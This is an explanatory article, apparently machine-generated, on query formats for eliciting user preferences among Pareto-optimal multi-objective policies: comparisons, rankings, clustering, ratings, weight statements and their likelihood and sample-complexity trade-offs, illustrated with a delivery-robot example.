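# Query formats for eliciting tradeoffs between multi-objective policies

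## Choosing a policy when objectives conflict, and five ways to ask

In multi-objective decision making, a branch of planning and machine learning, a system pursues several conflicting goals. An algorithm can compute the possible compromises, but it cannot determine which one a given person would like best. Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they want. A query format is the kind of question the system asks and the kind of answer it accepts. In the most common format, the person compares two options. In other formats, the person ranks options, sorts them into groups, scores each one, or states directly how much each goal matters.

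The operators of a water reservoir want to generate electricity, supply the farms downstream and avoid floods, but storing more water for the irrigation season raises the risk of flooding. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) criticise a common shortcut for such cases, in which an engineer combines all the goals into one numerical reward, trains the system and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer has to guess other people's priorities, and it is hard to predict how changing the numbers will change the behaviour. Doubling the reward for electricity, for example, may not double the electricity generated. When nobody can write down the user's preferences in advance, designers can instead work out the set of worthwhile compromises first and then use query formats to help the user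 pick one.

### Value vectors, the Pareto front and utility

A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation. With several objectives, the worth of a policy is a list of numbers, one per objective, giving the total reward the agent can expect on each. This list is the policy's value vector. Consider a delivery robot with four possible policies, each with a score out of ten for speed and for safety:

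| Policy | Speed | Safety | Utility for a user with weight 0.6 on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B would dominate a fifth policy with scores (7, 4), so the designer could discard that policy. None of the four policies in the table dominates another, because each gain in safety reduces speed. They therefore all lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives a simpler example with three results, (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0), and nobody can pick the best one without more information. The front depends on what the robot can do and not on anyone's preferences, so a designer who knows it exactly still does not know which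 policy to run.

The missing piece is the user's utility function, which turns a value vector into one number that says how much this user likes it. The simplest kind is linear utility, a weighted sum of the objectives. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and each weight says how much one unit of its objective contributes. For the user in the table,

utility = 0.6 × speed + 0.4 × safety,

so B comes to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 and is the best of the four. A user with weight 0.8 on speed would do best with A, at 7.6, and a user with weight 0.3 with D, at 7.2. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, point to the same divergence between governments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sweden tried to limit the disruption to society, while the Netherlands put more emphasis on infection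 rates and hospital capacity and imposed lockdowns and a curfew.

Linear utility is a convenient assumption about a person's preferences, but it does not always hold. Suppose the middle result in the three-way example were (4, 4) instead of (5, 5). It would still lie on the Pareto front, but no set of weights could make it the best choice, because one of the two extremes always scores at least 5. Someone who would not accept a zero on either objective would still choose it. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hard limit in radiation treatment for cervical cancer, where clinicians hope to cover more than 95% of the tumour but will not let the dose to the bladder reach 601 centigray, however good the coverage. For reasons like these, *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting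 Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) assumes only that utility rises with every objective.

With four policies, the designer could show the user the table, but real fronts are larger. In a traffic project with the city of Amsterdam, Zintgraf and colleagues started from 256 simulated settings scored on 11 objectives, and 75 remained after they removed the dominated ones. Adding objectives enlarges the front further, since nearly every option becomes undominated. If the agent may choose at random between policies, the front can be infinite. A system that supports the choice therefore keeps a utility model, which is its running estimate of the user's utility function. It updates the estimate after each answer and uses it to decide which policies to ask about next.

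### One user, five formats

Suppose that the robot's designers do not know the weight of 0.6, and that the user answers without error.

In a pairwise comparison, the user says which of two policies is better. This user picks B over C. Quadt and colleagues list 21 interactive algorithms that learn from judgments about solutions, 11 of which use only pairwise comparisons. Five ask the user to pick a solution, typically the best of a set. Few ask the user to rank solutions or sort them into good and bad.

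In a ranking, the user orders three or more policies from best to worst. Given all four policies, the user ranks them B, C, A, D.

In clustering, the user sorts the policies into a few ordered groups, such as best, good and bad, but does not have to order the policies within a group. This user might call B the best, C and A good, and D bad. The utilities do not determine the boundary between good and bad, so a stricter user with the same utilities could put A in the bad group with D. In the version that Zintgraf and colleagues tested, the best group contains exactly one policy.

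An absolute rating scores one policy at a time on a fixed scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, a user who rounds utility to the nearest whole number gives B a 7, A and C a 6, and D a 5, so the ratings don't show the difference between A and C. The coarsest scale has two points, thumbs up and thumbs down. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, warn that different people can mean different things by a thumbs-up.

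In a weight statement, the user says how much each objective matters without judging any policy. When asked to divide 100 points between speed and safety, this user gives 60 to speed and 40 to safety.

The weight statement is the only one of the five formats that asks about objectives. In the others, the user judges policies, and the system has to infer the tradeoff from those judgments. A weight statement avoids that inference only if the user's utility is linear and the user means by "60" what the designer means. Quadt and colleagues note that weights are not easy to interpret even in a plain weighted sum. A query can also combine the two approaches. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a set of weights with every comparison, because the right answer can change with them. With a weight of 0.6 on speed, B beats C, but with a weight of 0.4, C beats B by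 6.6 to 6.2.

All five formats assume that the user can trade one objective against another. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. They let an expert comparing two options answer that the first is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. In their account, an expert may decline to choose without being irrational when one option is faster and the other safer, and a clear preference arises only when one option dominates. No policy on a Pareto front dominates another, so an expert who followed this rule strictly would call every pair incomparable, and the answers would never single out a policy. Designing a system to find one best policy therefore requires assuming that the user will, if pressed, accept some exchange rate between the objectives.

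### When answers are noisy

People also misjudge, lose concentration and change their minds. The usual way to allow for this is a random utility model, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. The user has a true utility for each policy but cannot read it off exactly. Each time a question comes up, a random error shifts each utility up or down, and the user answers according to the shifted values. The user picks B over C when

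u(B) + ε_B > u(C) + ε_C,

where u is the true utility and ε the error. For the robot's user that means 6.8 + ε_B > 6.4 + ε_C. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the user picks B over C about 71 times in 100, and B over D about 98 times in 100. Close calls go wrong often and lopsided ones rarely.

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) treats each answer format as a filter on the same noisy utilities. One filter outputs their complete order, which is a ranking, and another outputs only the item with the highest noisy utility. A rating also fits, if the user reports where one noisy utility falls on the scale. The weight statement does not fit directly, because the user never consults the utility of a policy, so the error has to be added to the stated number instead.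 Chen and colleagues do this for a related kind of answer, treating the limits that clinicians set on each objective as noisy readings of the limits the clinicians have in mind.

Using the same model for every format makes the formats comparable, but it assumes that errors are the same size in each. Under this assumption, people order eight policies as reliably, policy for policy, as they choose between two. In practice, they may not. Goldberger and Rudi allow for this by letting ratings and comparisons differ in accuracy and cost.

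### What counts as one question

Comparing formats "at the same number of questions" sounds fair, but the phrase has at least four meanings. It can refer to the screens the user works through, the policies the user looks at, the comparisons the system obtains or the minutes the user spends. For the robot, one question in each format gives these counts:

| Question | Screens | Policies shown | Comparisons obtained |
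|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison of B and C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranking of all four | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Clustering of all four | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Absolute rating of C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight statement | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A ranking of k policies settles k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking the robot's four policies settles six. Clustering settles five, leaving out only A and C, which share a group. The counts also depend on which pairs are passed to the utility model. Zintgraf and colleagues passed only neighbouring pairs from a ranking, which would give three for the robot. From a clustering, they compared the best policy with each good one and each good one with each bad one, which would give four. By this count clustering yields more pairs than ranking, although the three neighbouring pairs in a ranking imply the other three.

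In their simulations, each new query introduced exactly one new policy, whatever the format. Equal numbers of queries therefore meant equal numbers of policies shown, but not equal numbers of comparisons or equal time. Real users given one minute per format answered about 15 pairwise queries but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries. A format that performs better per query can lose some or all of that advantage when performance is measured per minute.

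The number of comparisons can also be a poor measure of the time annotators spend. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds to read two long responses from a language model and pick the better one. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, and the researchers could build an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. Annotators apparently spent most of the time reading, which they had to do either way. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a comparison of paintings took 10.7 seconds on average and a direct rating took 27.3. For 1,000 paintings, five ratings each would take about 38 hours, while five comparisons each would take about 15 and ten would take about 30. The time saved therefore depends on how many comparisons one treats as equivalent to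 one rating.

Comparing formats at equal numbers of preference pairs can even reverse the result. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had simulated users train agents on six tasks, mostly in robotics. Some users compared two behaviours at a time, while others compared two groups of up to eight behaviours, so that one answer produced several preference pairs. With no limit on the number of pairs, the group format collected about 1,200 pairs against 400 and finished with an average reward 41.3% higher, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.11). With equal numbers of pairs, the group format did worse, with an average normalised reward of about 0 against 0.58 (p = 0.035). Kompatscher and colleagues call the second test unrealistic, because the point of comparing groups is to get more pairs out of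 each answer. They are right, but the test does show that the group format's pairs were less useful for training.

How to measure effort depends on what is scarce. The number of policies shown matters most when each takes hours of simulation to produce, and time matters most when a specialist has only half an hour. Chen and colleagues assigned one unit of effort to a pairwise answer and k units to a ranking of k options, then compared these estimates with real users' times. Pairwise answers took 2.8 seconds on average and full rankings took 11.5. Partial rankings took longer, at 16.7 seconds, probably because users first had to decide which options to rank.

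## What an answer in each format says about the user's utility

To learn from an answer, a designer needs a likelihood, which is a formula for how probable that answer would be if the user had a particular utility function. The system computes this probability for every utility function it is considering and gives more weight to those that make the answer more probable. Each query format needs its own formula. Some formats reveal only the order of the policies, while others also show how far apart they are in utility.

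### A likelihood for each format

For a pairwise comparison with independent bell-curve errors of standard deviation σ, the difference between the two errors has standard deviation √2 σ, so

P(B over C) = Φ((u(B) − u(C)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the probit model. For the robot's user, the gap between B and C is 0.4 and σ is 0.5, which gives the earlier figure of 71 times in 100. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the right, the formula becomes logistic:

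P(B over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(B) − u(C)) / s)),

where s sets the size of the errors. This version is known as the Bradley–Terry model. The choice between the two makes little difference here. Gumbel errors with the same standard deviation (s = 0.39) lead the user to pick B over C 74 times in 100 instead of 71, and B over D 97 times instead of 98.

The logistic formula extends easily to rankings. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the user picks the best policy of all, then the best of those left, and so on. Writing b for exp(u(B)/s), and likewise for the other policies,

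P(B, C, A, D) = b/(b + c + a + d) × c/(c + a + d) × a/(a + d).

The robot's user gives the correct ranking with a probability of only 0.62 × 0.60 × 0.89 = 0.33, even though it is the most likely of the 24 possible rankings. The model also assumes that the odds of choosing B over C stay the same no matter which other policies are shown, or how many.

For clustering, Zintgraf and colleagues apply the probit formula to each pair they draw from the groups (here B over C, B over A, C over D and A over D) and multiply the four probabilities. Multiplying is correct only if the user judged each pair independently. Someone who sorts four policies on one screen probably forms a single impression of B, and any error in that impression affects both comparisons involving B. The same problem arises when a system splits a ranking into pairs.

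Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, simulated a person choosing between home temperatures, with one fixed error per temperature, and generated 80 comparisons. A model that treated the comparisons as independent fitted the errors as real preferences and understated the uncertainty in the result. They correct this by estimating the error on each option along with its utility. For clusters whose sizes are fixed in advance, a simpler remedy is to add up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every ranking that fits the groups. The robot's user would give the ranking B, C, A, D with probability 0.33 and B, A, C, D with probability 0.21, so the clusters have probability 0.54.

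For an absolute rating, the designer assumes that the user has thresholds on the utility scale. A user who rounds to the nearest whole number has thresholds at 5.5 and 6.5, and gives a 6 when the noisy utility falls between them:

P(rating of 6) = Φ((6.5 − u)/σ) − Φ((5.5 − u)/σ).

Policy C, with a utility of 6.4, gets a 6 about 54% of the time and a 7 about 41% of the time. For another user, the designer would replace 5.5 and 6.5 with that user's thresholds.

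When a user states weights by dividing 100 points among the objectives, the error is in the stated numbers, so if the user gives speed 60 points, its true weight is most likely near 0.6. The size of this error is a separate unknown, because a user's comparisons do not show how carefully they divide the points.

### Order and distance

If the user makes no errors, comparisons and rankings reveal only the order of the policies, however many questions the user answers. The robot's user has utilities of 6.8, 6.4, 6.2 and 5.4 for B, C, A and D. Someone with utilities of 100, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same answers, even though any policy except B would serve this person badly. Clustering reveals less, because it leaves the order of policies within each group unknown.

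How often a user makes errors indicates the size of the utility gap between two policies, because errors are more common when the gap is small. Suppose a user picks B over C 71.4% of the time and B over D 97.6% of the time. Under the probit model, the gap between B and D must be 3.5 times the gap between B and C, which is correct for the robot's user (1.4 against 0.4). Under the logistic model, the same percentages imply a ratio of 4.1. The estimated gaps therefore depend partly on the error distribution the designer assumed. Few people would answer the same question a hundred times, so a real system has to pool answers about different policies and has little data to check the assumed distribution.

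Even when the shape of the error distribution is known, comparisons can't determine the zero point or scale of the user's utilities. Adding a constant to every utility changes no answer. Doubling all the utilities and errors together doesn't either, so a careless user with strong preferences looks the same as a careful user with weak ones.

Allowing the user to call two policies equally good also gives information about how far apart their utilities are. In a model that Benavoli and Azzimonti take from the psychologist Duncan Luce, the user sees no difference between two options unless their utilities differ by more than a threshold, the just noticeable difference. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot's user cannot tell B from C or C from A, yet prefers B to A. These answers would be contradictory if "no difference" meant exactly equal utility. If the threshold is known, each "no difference"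 answer puts an upper limit on the gap between two utilities.

Ratings raise a similar problem, because a designer who doesn't know the user's thresholds learns only which policies the user rated higher than others. Raising every utility and threshold by one point would leave the ratings unchanged.

### One unknown weight

Assuming linear utility makes order much more informative, because the value vectors then supply the scale. Suppose that the robot's designers know that utility is linear but do not know w, the weight on speed, and that the user makes no errors. The utilities are 2 + 7w for A, 5 + 3w for B, 7 − w for C and 9 − 6w for D. If the user prefers B to C, then 5 + 3w > 7 − w, so w is above 0.5. Doing the same for all six pairs divides the possible weights into seven ranges:

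| Weight on speed | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | D, C, B, A |
| 0.4 to 0.444 | C, D, B, A |
| 0.444 to 0.5 | C, B, D, A |
| 0.5 to 0.538 | B, C, D, A |
| 0.538 to 0.625 | B, C, A, D |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | B, A, C, D |
| 0.75 to 1 | A, B, C, D |

Only 7 of the 24 possible orders fit a linear utility. If the user gives any of the other 17, either the user made a mistake or their utility is not linear.

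This comparison of the formats assumes that every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the user answers. If the user answers without error, the expected information from a question, in bits, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each answer. For example, a yes-or-no question provides one bit when both answers are equally likely.

| Question | Answer | Weights that remain | Expected information (bits) |
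|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | B | 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 |
| Which of the four is best? | B | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.86 |
| Sort into one best, two good, one bad | B; C and A; D | 0.538 to 0.75 | 2.02 |
| Rank all four | B, C, A, D | 0.538 to 0.625 | 2.32 |
| Divide 100 points, to the nearest 10 | 60 for speed | 0.55 to 0.65 | 3.42 |
| Rate all four, thresholds known | B 7, C 6, A 6, D 5 | 0.583 to 0.643 | 3.83 |

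B is the best policy for any weight between 0.5 and 0.75, so clustering is enough to settle the choice, and the extra precision of the ranking does not change it. Naming the best policy would also be enough, as would two comparisons, B against C and B against A. The extra precision can matter later if the designers add another policy. For example, a policy with 8.6 for speed and 4 for safety beats B whenever w is above 0.625. The ranking has already ruled out weights that high, but after clustering the designers would have to ask the user again.

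The last row of the table depends on the designers knowing that the user rounds to the nearest whole number. If they do not know the thresholds, the four ratings give the same range for w as clustering, 0.538 to 0.75. Knowing the thresholds matters even more for a single rating. With known thresholds, D's score of 5 puts w between 0.583 and 0.75, which shows that B is best, and rating D alone gives an expected 2.75 bits of information, more than ranking all four policies. With unknown thresholds, this rating gives no information about w.

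In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) states that one label provides at most log₂(n) bits of information, where n is the number of possible labels. The limit is 1.6 bits for "bad", "neutral" and "good", and 3.3 bits for a ten-point scale. In Bıyık's method for tuning the gait of a robotic exoskeleton, the wearer labels each gait and also compares it with the previous one, because labels cannot distinguish between two gaits in the same category.

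### A policy that no weight makes best

A fifth policy, E, scores 6.5 for speed and 6.4 for safety. Like the (4, 4) result in the earlier three-way example, it lies on the Pareto front. But no weight makes it the best, because it beats B only if w is below 0.483 and beats C only if w is above 0.545. At equal weights it scores 6.45, close to the 6.5 of both B and C. A user who judges each policy by the worse of its two scores would choose E, because its worse score is 6.4, compared with 6 for C, 5 for B, 3 for D and 2 for A.

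This example works only if the robot must commit to one policy. If it could use B on a quarter of its deliveries and C on the rest, it would average 6.5 on both objectives and dominate E. Zintgraf and colleagues explain that when such mixtures are allowed, designers can build the whole Pareto front from the policies that are best for some set of weights.

If the user prefers E to B and also E to C, no linear utility can explain both answers, though one could explain either answer alone. Comparisons can therefore expose a wrong assumption about the shape of the utility function, provided that the system asks about policies such as E. A weight statement cannot, because any numbers the user gives describe some linear utility. For example, a user who judges policies by their worse score might well divide the points 50–50, and the designers would then choose B or C.

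When answers are noisy, a pair that contradicts linear utility is evidence against it but doesn't rule it out. If errors are normally distributed with σ = 0.5, as before, a linear user would give both answers at most 27% of the time, whatever the weight, while a user who judges by the worse score would give them 70% of the time. One such pair is weak grounds for rejecting linear utility, but five independent pairs would favour the worse-score explanation by about 110 to 1.

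### Asking how strong a preference is

The order of a user's preferences is enough to pick the best policy from a fixed list if the user has judged every policy on it. The strength of those preferences matters when the system has to combine judgments about separate situations. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two language models. Model B gives the better answer to two prompts out of three, but Model A corrects a critical medical error on the third and is far more useful overall. To measure such differences, the researchers gave people a fixed budget for all the prompts and asked how much they would pay for the better answer to each.

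Asking about strength of preference systematically takes far too many questions. Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, separate the order of the options from a second order, which records whether replacing b with a is a bigger improvement than replacing d with c. By their count, ten options require 45 questions for the first order and 4,950 for the second. They propose two shortcuts. One is to ask the user to label the strength of each preference, and the other is to treat a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference. Timing answers takes no extra effort from the user, but people may also answer slowly because there is a lot to read.

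In scale feedback, the user compares two options by moving a slider towards the better one. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık et al., 2021) assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the utility gap until it reaches the end of the scale, at 1 or −1. It reaches the end when the gap is a fraction α of the largest gap between any two options, and α varies between users. For the robot's user, the largest gap among the original four policies is 1.4, between B and D. If α is 1, this user moves the slider 0.4/1.4 = 0.29 of the way towards B when comparing B with C, and 0.6/1.4 = 0.43 of the way when comparing B with A.

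A slider answer short of the end gives an equation, while a plain comparison gives only an inequality. In the robot example, two slider answers reveal w exactly even if the designers do not know α, because α cancels out when they divide one by the other:

(3 − 4w) / (4w − 2) = 0.43 / 0.29 = 1.5, so w = 0.6.

Comparisons among the same four policies cannot narrow w further than 0.538 to 0.625. When the user pushes the slider to the end, the answer again gives only an inequality. To allow for error, Wilde and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the slider's position and round it to the nearest step, which gives the same kind of likelihood as a rating.

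They proved that, when users answer without errors, slider answers never leave a larger worst-case error than plain choices on the same questions. They then tested the method with noisy simulated users in a driving task with ten features, comparing the slider with a choice between the first option, the second and "about equal". After 20 questions selected for information gain, the cosine similarity between estimated and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice. The difference in the behaviour the system picked was much smaller, with the slider reaching 100% of the best possible reward and the three-way choice 97%.

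In two user studies, 18 and 14 people taught a robot arm how to serve a drink. Models trained on slider answers predicted users' later slider answers better (p < 0.001), but users did not rate the resulting behaviour significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder to use. Similarly, in the robot example, a more precise weight did not change the choice of B. Errors were also larger than in the simulation. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the noise at 0.35 of the distance from the middle of the slider to its end, compared with 0.1 for the main simulated users. With noise of 0.35, the user in the robot example would put the slider on the wrong side about one time in five when comparing B with C.

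Feng, Jiang and colleagues' *Comparing Comparisons* (2025) infers preference strength without asking for a number. In its distinguishability query, the user sees two pairs of options, says which pair is easier to judge, and then says which option they prefer in that pair only. The reasoning is that a larger utility gap makes a comparison easier. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) formalises this idea with a utility function whose differences represent preference strength and whose absolute differences represent ease of comparison.

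Suppose the robot's user sees the pairs B–C and A–C. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.2, so the user says B–C is easier. For a linear utility, this is true only if w is between 0.583 and 0.75, so B must be best. The follow-up preference for B over C adds nothing here, though it would for some other weights. The query yields 1.38 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for B against C alone. Feng and colleagues expect it to reduce mental effort because users can skip the harder pair. They also report faster learning on standard test tasks, particularly in classical control.

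The assumption that ease depends only on the utility gap may not hold when there are several objectives. If one policy is slightly better than another on both speed and safety, the comparison is easy even though the gap is tiny. Two policies on a Pareto front always involve a tradeoff, but their scores on an objective may be close, such as 9 and 8, or far apart, such as 9 and 3. A user who struggles with large tradeoffs would call such a comparison difficult even when the utility gap was wide, and the system would wrongly infer that the gap was small.

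### What comparisons recover when the model is wrong

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what happens when a designer fits a Bradley–Terry model to data that may not follow one. The model requires the odds to multiply, so if people prefer B to C by 3 to 1 and C to A by 2 to 1, they must prefer B to A by 6 to 1. When the odds multiply, the model can recover the true choice probabilities, even if nobody consulted a utility function. For example, the odds multiply when a designer builds the dataset by drawing each preferred answer from a "good" source and, independently, each rejected answer from a "bad" one. A close fit therefore does not prove that a person has the utilities the model assigns.

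When the odds do not multiply, or when the designer has restricted the form of the utility function, training produces the closest available model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this is the model with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data, so the choice of questions can change the result even with unlimited answers.

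In the robot example, the choice of query can change which policy the designers choose. Suppose they assume that utility is linear and fit a single weight w to the answers of the user who judges policies by their worse score, with logistic errors of s = 0.39. If they ask only about E and B, the true utility gap is 1.4 and the linear gap is 1.4 − 2.9w, so they conclude that w = 0 and choose D. If they ask only about E and C, the true gap is 0.4 and the linear gap is 1.1w − 0.6, so they conclude that w = 0.91 and choose A. D and A are the two policies this user likes least. In both cases the linear model predicts the answers perfectly, so the designers can't detect the mistake from the answers.

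If the designers ask about both pairs equally often, the best-fitting weight is about 0.28, and they again choose D. Collecting more answers to the same questions would only make them more certain of the wrong weight. But this time they could discover that the linear model does not fit by comparing its predictions with the user's choices for each pair. The fitted model predicts that the user will pick E over C about 32 times in 100, and the user does so 74 times.

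Giving each policy its own score, instead of calculating it from weights, would solve the problem for this user. The scores could match the user's real utilities, and E would rank first once the designers had compared it with enough of the other policies. But separate scores can't be used to predict the utility of a policy that the user has not yet judged. A flexible utility function, such as the Gaussian processes that Zintgraf and colleagues use, is a middle option because it can fit the answers while still assuming that similar policies have similar utilities.

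Designers can also drop the utility function and train a classifier to predict which of two options the user will prefer. Benavoli and Azzimonti tested this with simulated preferences about temperature and humidity, using 130 comparisons for training. Two standard classifiers predicted 86% and 85% of new comparisons correctly, while a model that assumed an underlying utility function predicted 95% correctly. When x beat y and y beat z in the training data, the utility model always predicted that x would beat z, while the classifiers did so 94% of the time. The simulated user had a utility function, so the test favoured the model that assumed one.

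## Theory of how many questions each format needs

The bits in the previous section measure how much information one answer gives. To plan a session, designers also need to know how many answers it takes to reach a goal, such as finding the best policy or ranking them all. That number depends on whether an answer also gives information about policies the user has not seen. It does in results that assume a utility function over the objectives, but not in those that treat the policies as a fixed list with unrelated utilities.

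### Rankings and winners on a fixed list

Alovisetti and colleagues study a user who sees the same list of n options each time and either ranks all of them or names only the best. They assume a random utility model with log-concave errors, a family that includes the normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions. The designer needs to know only an upper limit V on the variance of the errors. The goal is a ranking that, with probability at least 1 − δ, misplaces two options relative to each other only if their utilities differ by less than ε. With full rankings, the number of answers required is of the order of

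(V/ε²) × log(1/δ),

apart from further logarithmic factors. Alovisetti and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this and prove that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case.

The algorithm splits each ranking into pairs and counts how often each option ranks above each of the others. If two utilities differ by ε, the better option comes first with probability 1/2 + η/2, where η is at least ε/√(6V) for small gaps. Telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one takes about 1/η² tosses, which explains the V/ε² factor. The robot's user, whose errors have standard deviation 0.5, ranks C above A only 61% of the time because the gap between their utilities is 0.2. The majority is right with 95% probability after about 50 rankings, and a gap half as large would take about four times as many. The length of the list adds only a logarithmic factor, since every ranking orders every pair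 and, in this model, errors do not grow with the list.

When the user names only the winner, the number of answers rises to the order of

V/(P_min × ε²) × log(1/δ),

where P_min is the probability of winning for the option that wins least often. This probability cannot exceed 1/n, so the bound is at least n times as large as for full rankings. Suppose the robot has an extra policy F, with 2 for speed and 10 for safety, which gives it a utility of 5.2. With Gumbel errors, the user names each policy as the best of the five this often:

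| Policy | Utility | Named best |
|---|---|---|
| B | 6.8 | 62% |
| C | 6.4 | 22% |
| A | 6.2 | 13% |
| D | 5.4 | 1.7% |
| F | 5.2 | 1.0% |

Every full ranking shows whether the user put D or F higher, but a winner-only answer helps order them only when one of them wins, which happens less than 3% of the time. The algorithm needs enough wins from the option that wins least often, which is why there is a division by P_min. If the errors were too small for some option ever to win, no number of winner-only answers would reveal its place.

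Saha and Gopalan claimed earlier that winner-only answers require only about n/ε² questions. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how mistakes are measured. Saha and Gopalan used differences in exp(u) instead of u. These differences are close to zero for options with very low utility, so almost any order at the bottom of the list satisfies their criterion.

That tolerance is reasonable when choosing a policy, because the order of D and F doesn't matter if neither will be used. B or C wins 84 times in 100, so a winner-only answer is almost as useful as a ranking for deciding between these two leading candidates. The large penalty applies to designers who want the whole order. They could avoid much of it by showing users only D and F, but Alovisetti and colleagues leave questions about parts of the list to future work. They also leave out answers that fall between a winner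 and a full ranking, such as the user's top three.

### Stopping when only the best option matters

A designer who wants only the best option can skip most of the possible pairs. With 15 options there are 105 pairs, and many involve two poor options. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing the next pair and another for deciding when to stop. Users give a ratio for each pair they see, such as "B is twice as good as C", and no pair repeats. The options again form a fixed list.

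Calvo Pascual and Mazurek model the logarithm of each ratio as the true difference between two log-utilities plus a normal error with variance σ². The estimated difference between options i and j then has variance σ²R, where R is the electrical resistance between i and j in a circuit with one unit resistor for every comparison made. If the user has compared B with A and A with C, but never B with C, the resistance between B and C is 2. Asking the user to compare B with C lowers it to R/(1 + R) = 2/3, and they prove that no other single question lowers it as much.

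Their method recalculates the ranking after every answer and asks the user to compare the current leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with. For each other option, it computes the probability that choosing the leader instead would lose more than a tolerated share of utility. It stops when these probabilities add up to less than a chosen limit. In simulations with a 5% tolerance, this rule avoided between 11% and 36% of the additional comparisons allowed. In the runs that stopped under the rule, the loss exceeded the tolerance at most 9.5% of the time, against a limit of 10%. The reduction is modest partly because adding up the probabilities overstates the risk when several options are close to the leader.

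### What coarse ratings cost

Ratings can order a fixed list too, but a coarse scale places options in groups. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) calculates how many people are needed to turn such groups into a fine order. Each person has a personal threshold and gives a thumbs-up to every option above it. Everyone agrees on the true order and rates without error, but the designer does not know the thresholds. The first person's ratings divide the list into two groups, and each additional person's ratings split one more group if their threshold falls inside it.

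To measure the remaining uncertainty, Villemaud and colleagues take the two most different orders that fit all the answers and add up how many places each option moves between them. With n options and m people, where m is much larger than n, the expected total is about

2n²D/m,

where D depends on how well the thresholds match the options' scores. D is 1 when scores and thresholds have the same distribution, and larger otherwise. With 100 options, D = 1 and 10,000 people, the total is 2, which corresponds to one pair of neighbours still in doubt. Keeping the total constant as the list grows therefore takes a number of people proportional to n². A standard sorting method needs fewer than 600 error-free comparisons to put 100 options in perfect order, and in general a number proportional to n log n.

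Two options with neighbouring scores stay tied until someone's threshold falls between them. If scores and thresholds are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that a given person's threshold does this equals the gap between the two scores. With 100 random scores, the smallest gap is typically around 1/10,000, so it takes on the order of 10,000 people for a threshold to fall in it. If the scores were equally spaced, about n log n people would be enough to order n options. For random scores, the expected number of people needed for a perfect order is infinite, because very small gaps are common enough to dominate the average.

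A coarse order needs far fewer questions. If the number of people grows only in proportion to n, each option lands, on average, within a constant number of places of its true position. Villemaud and colleagues' algorithm needs about n log n ratings for this, because it uses a binary search to find each person's threshold and then asks only about options close to it. Adding levels to the scale also reduces the number of people needed. A ten-point scale has nine thresholds per person, so it needs a ninth as many people.

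The factor D matters for Pareto fronts because designers have already removed the dominated policies. If nearly all the remaining policies were in the upper half of the scale but thresholds were spread evenly over the whole scale, D would be about 2, and the same precision would require twice as many people. Asking "Is this one of the better policies?" instead of "Is this policy good?" would move the thresholds to where the policies are.

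The method relies on raters having different thresholds, and that variety is lost when choosing a policy for one user. A user who rates without error on a ten-point scale can sort the list into at most ten groups, and further ratings will never split a group. Using error-free sorting as the benchmark somewhat favors pairwise comparisons, since real people make errors in those too. But Villemaud and colleagues also assumed error-free raters, so the extra questions that ratings need are due entirely to the coarse scale and the unknown thresholds.

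### Combining ratings and comparisons

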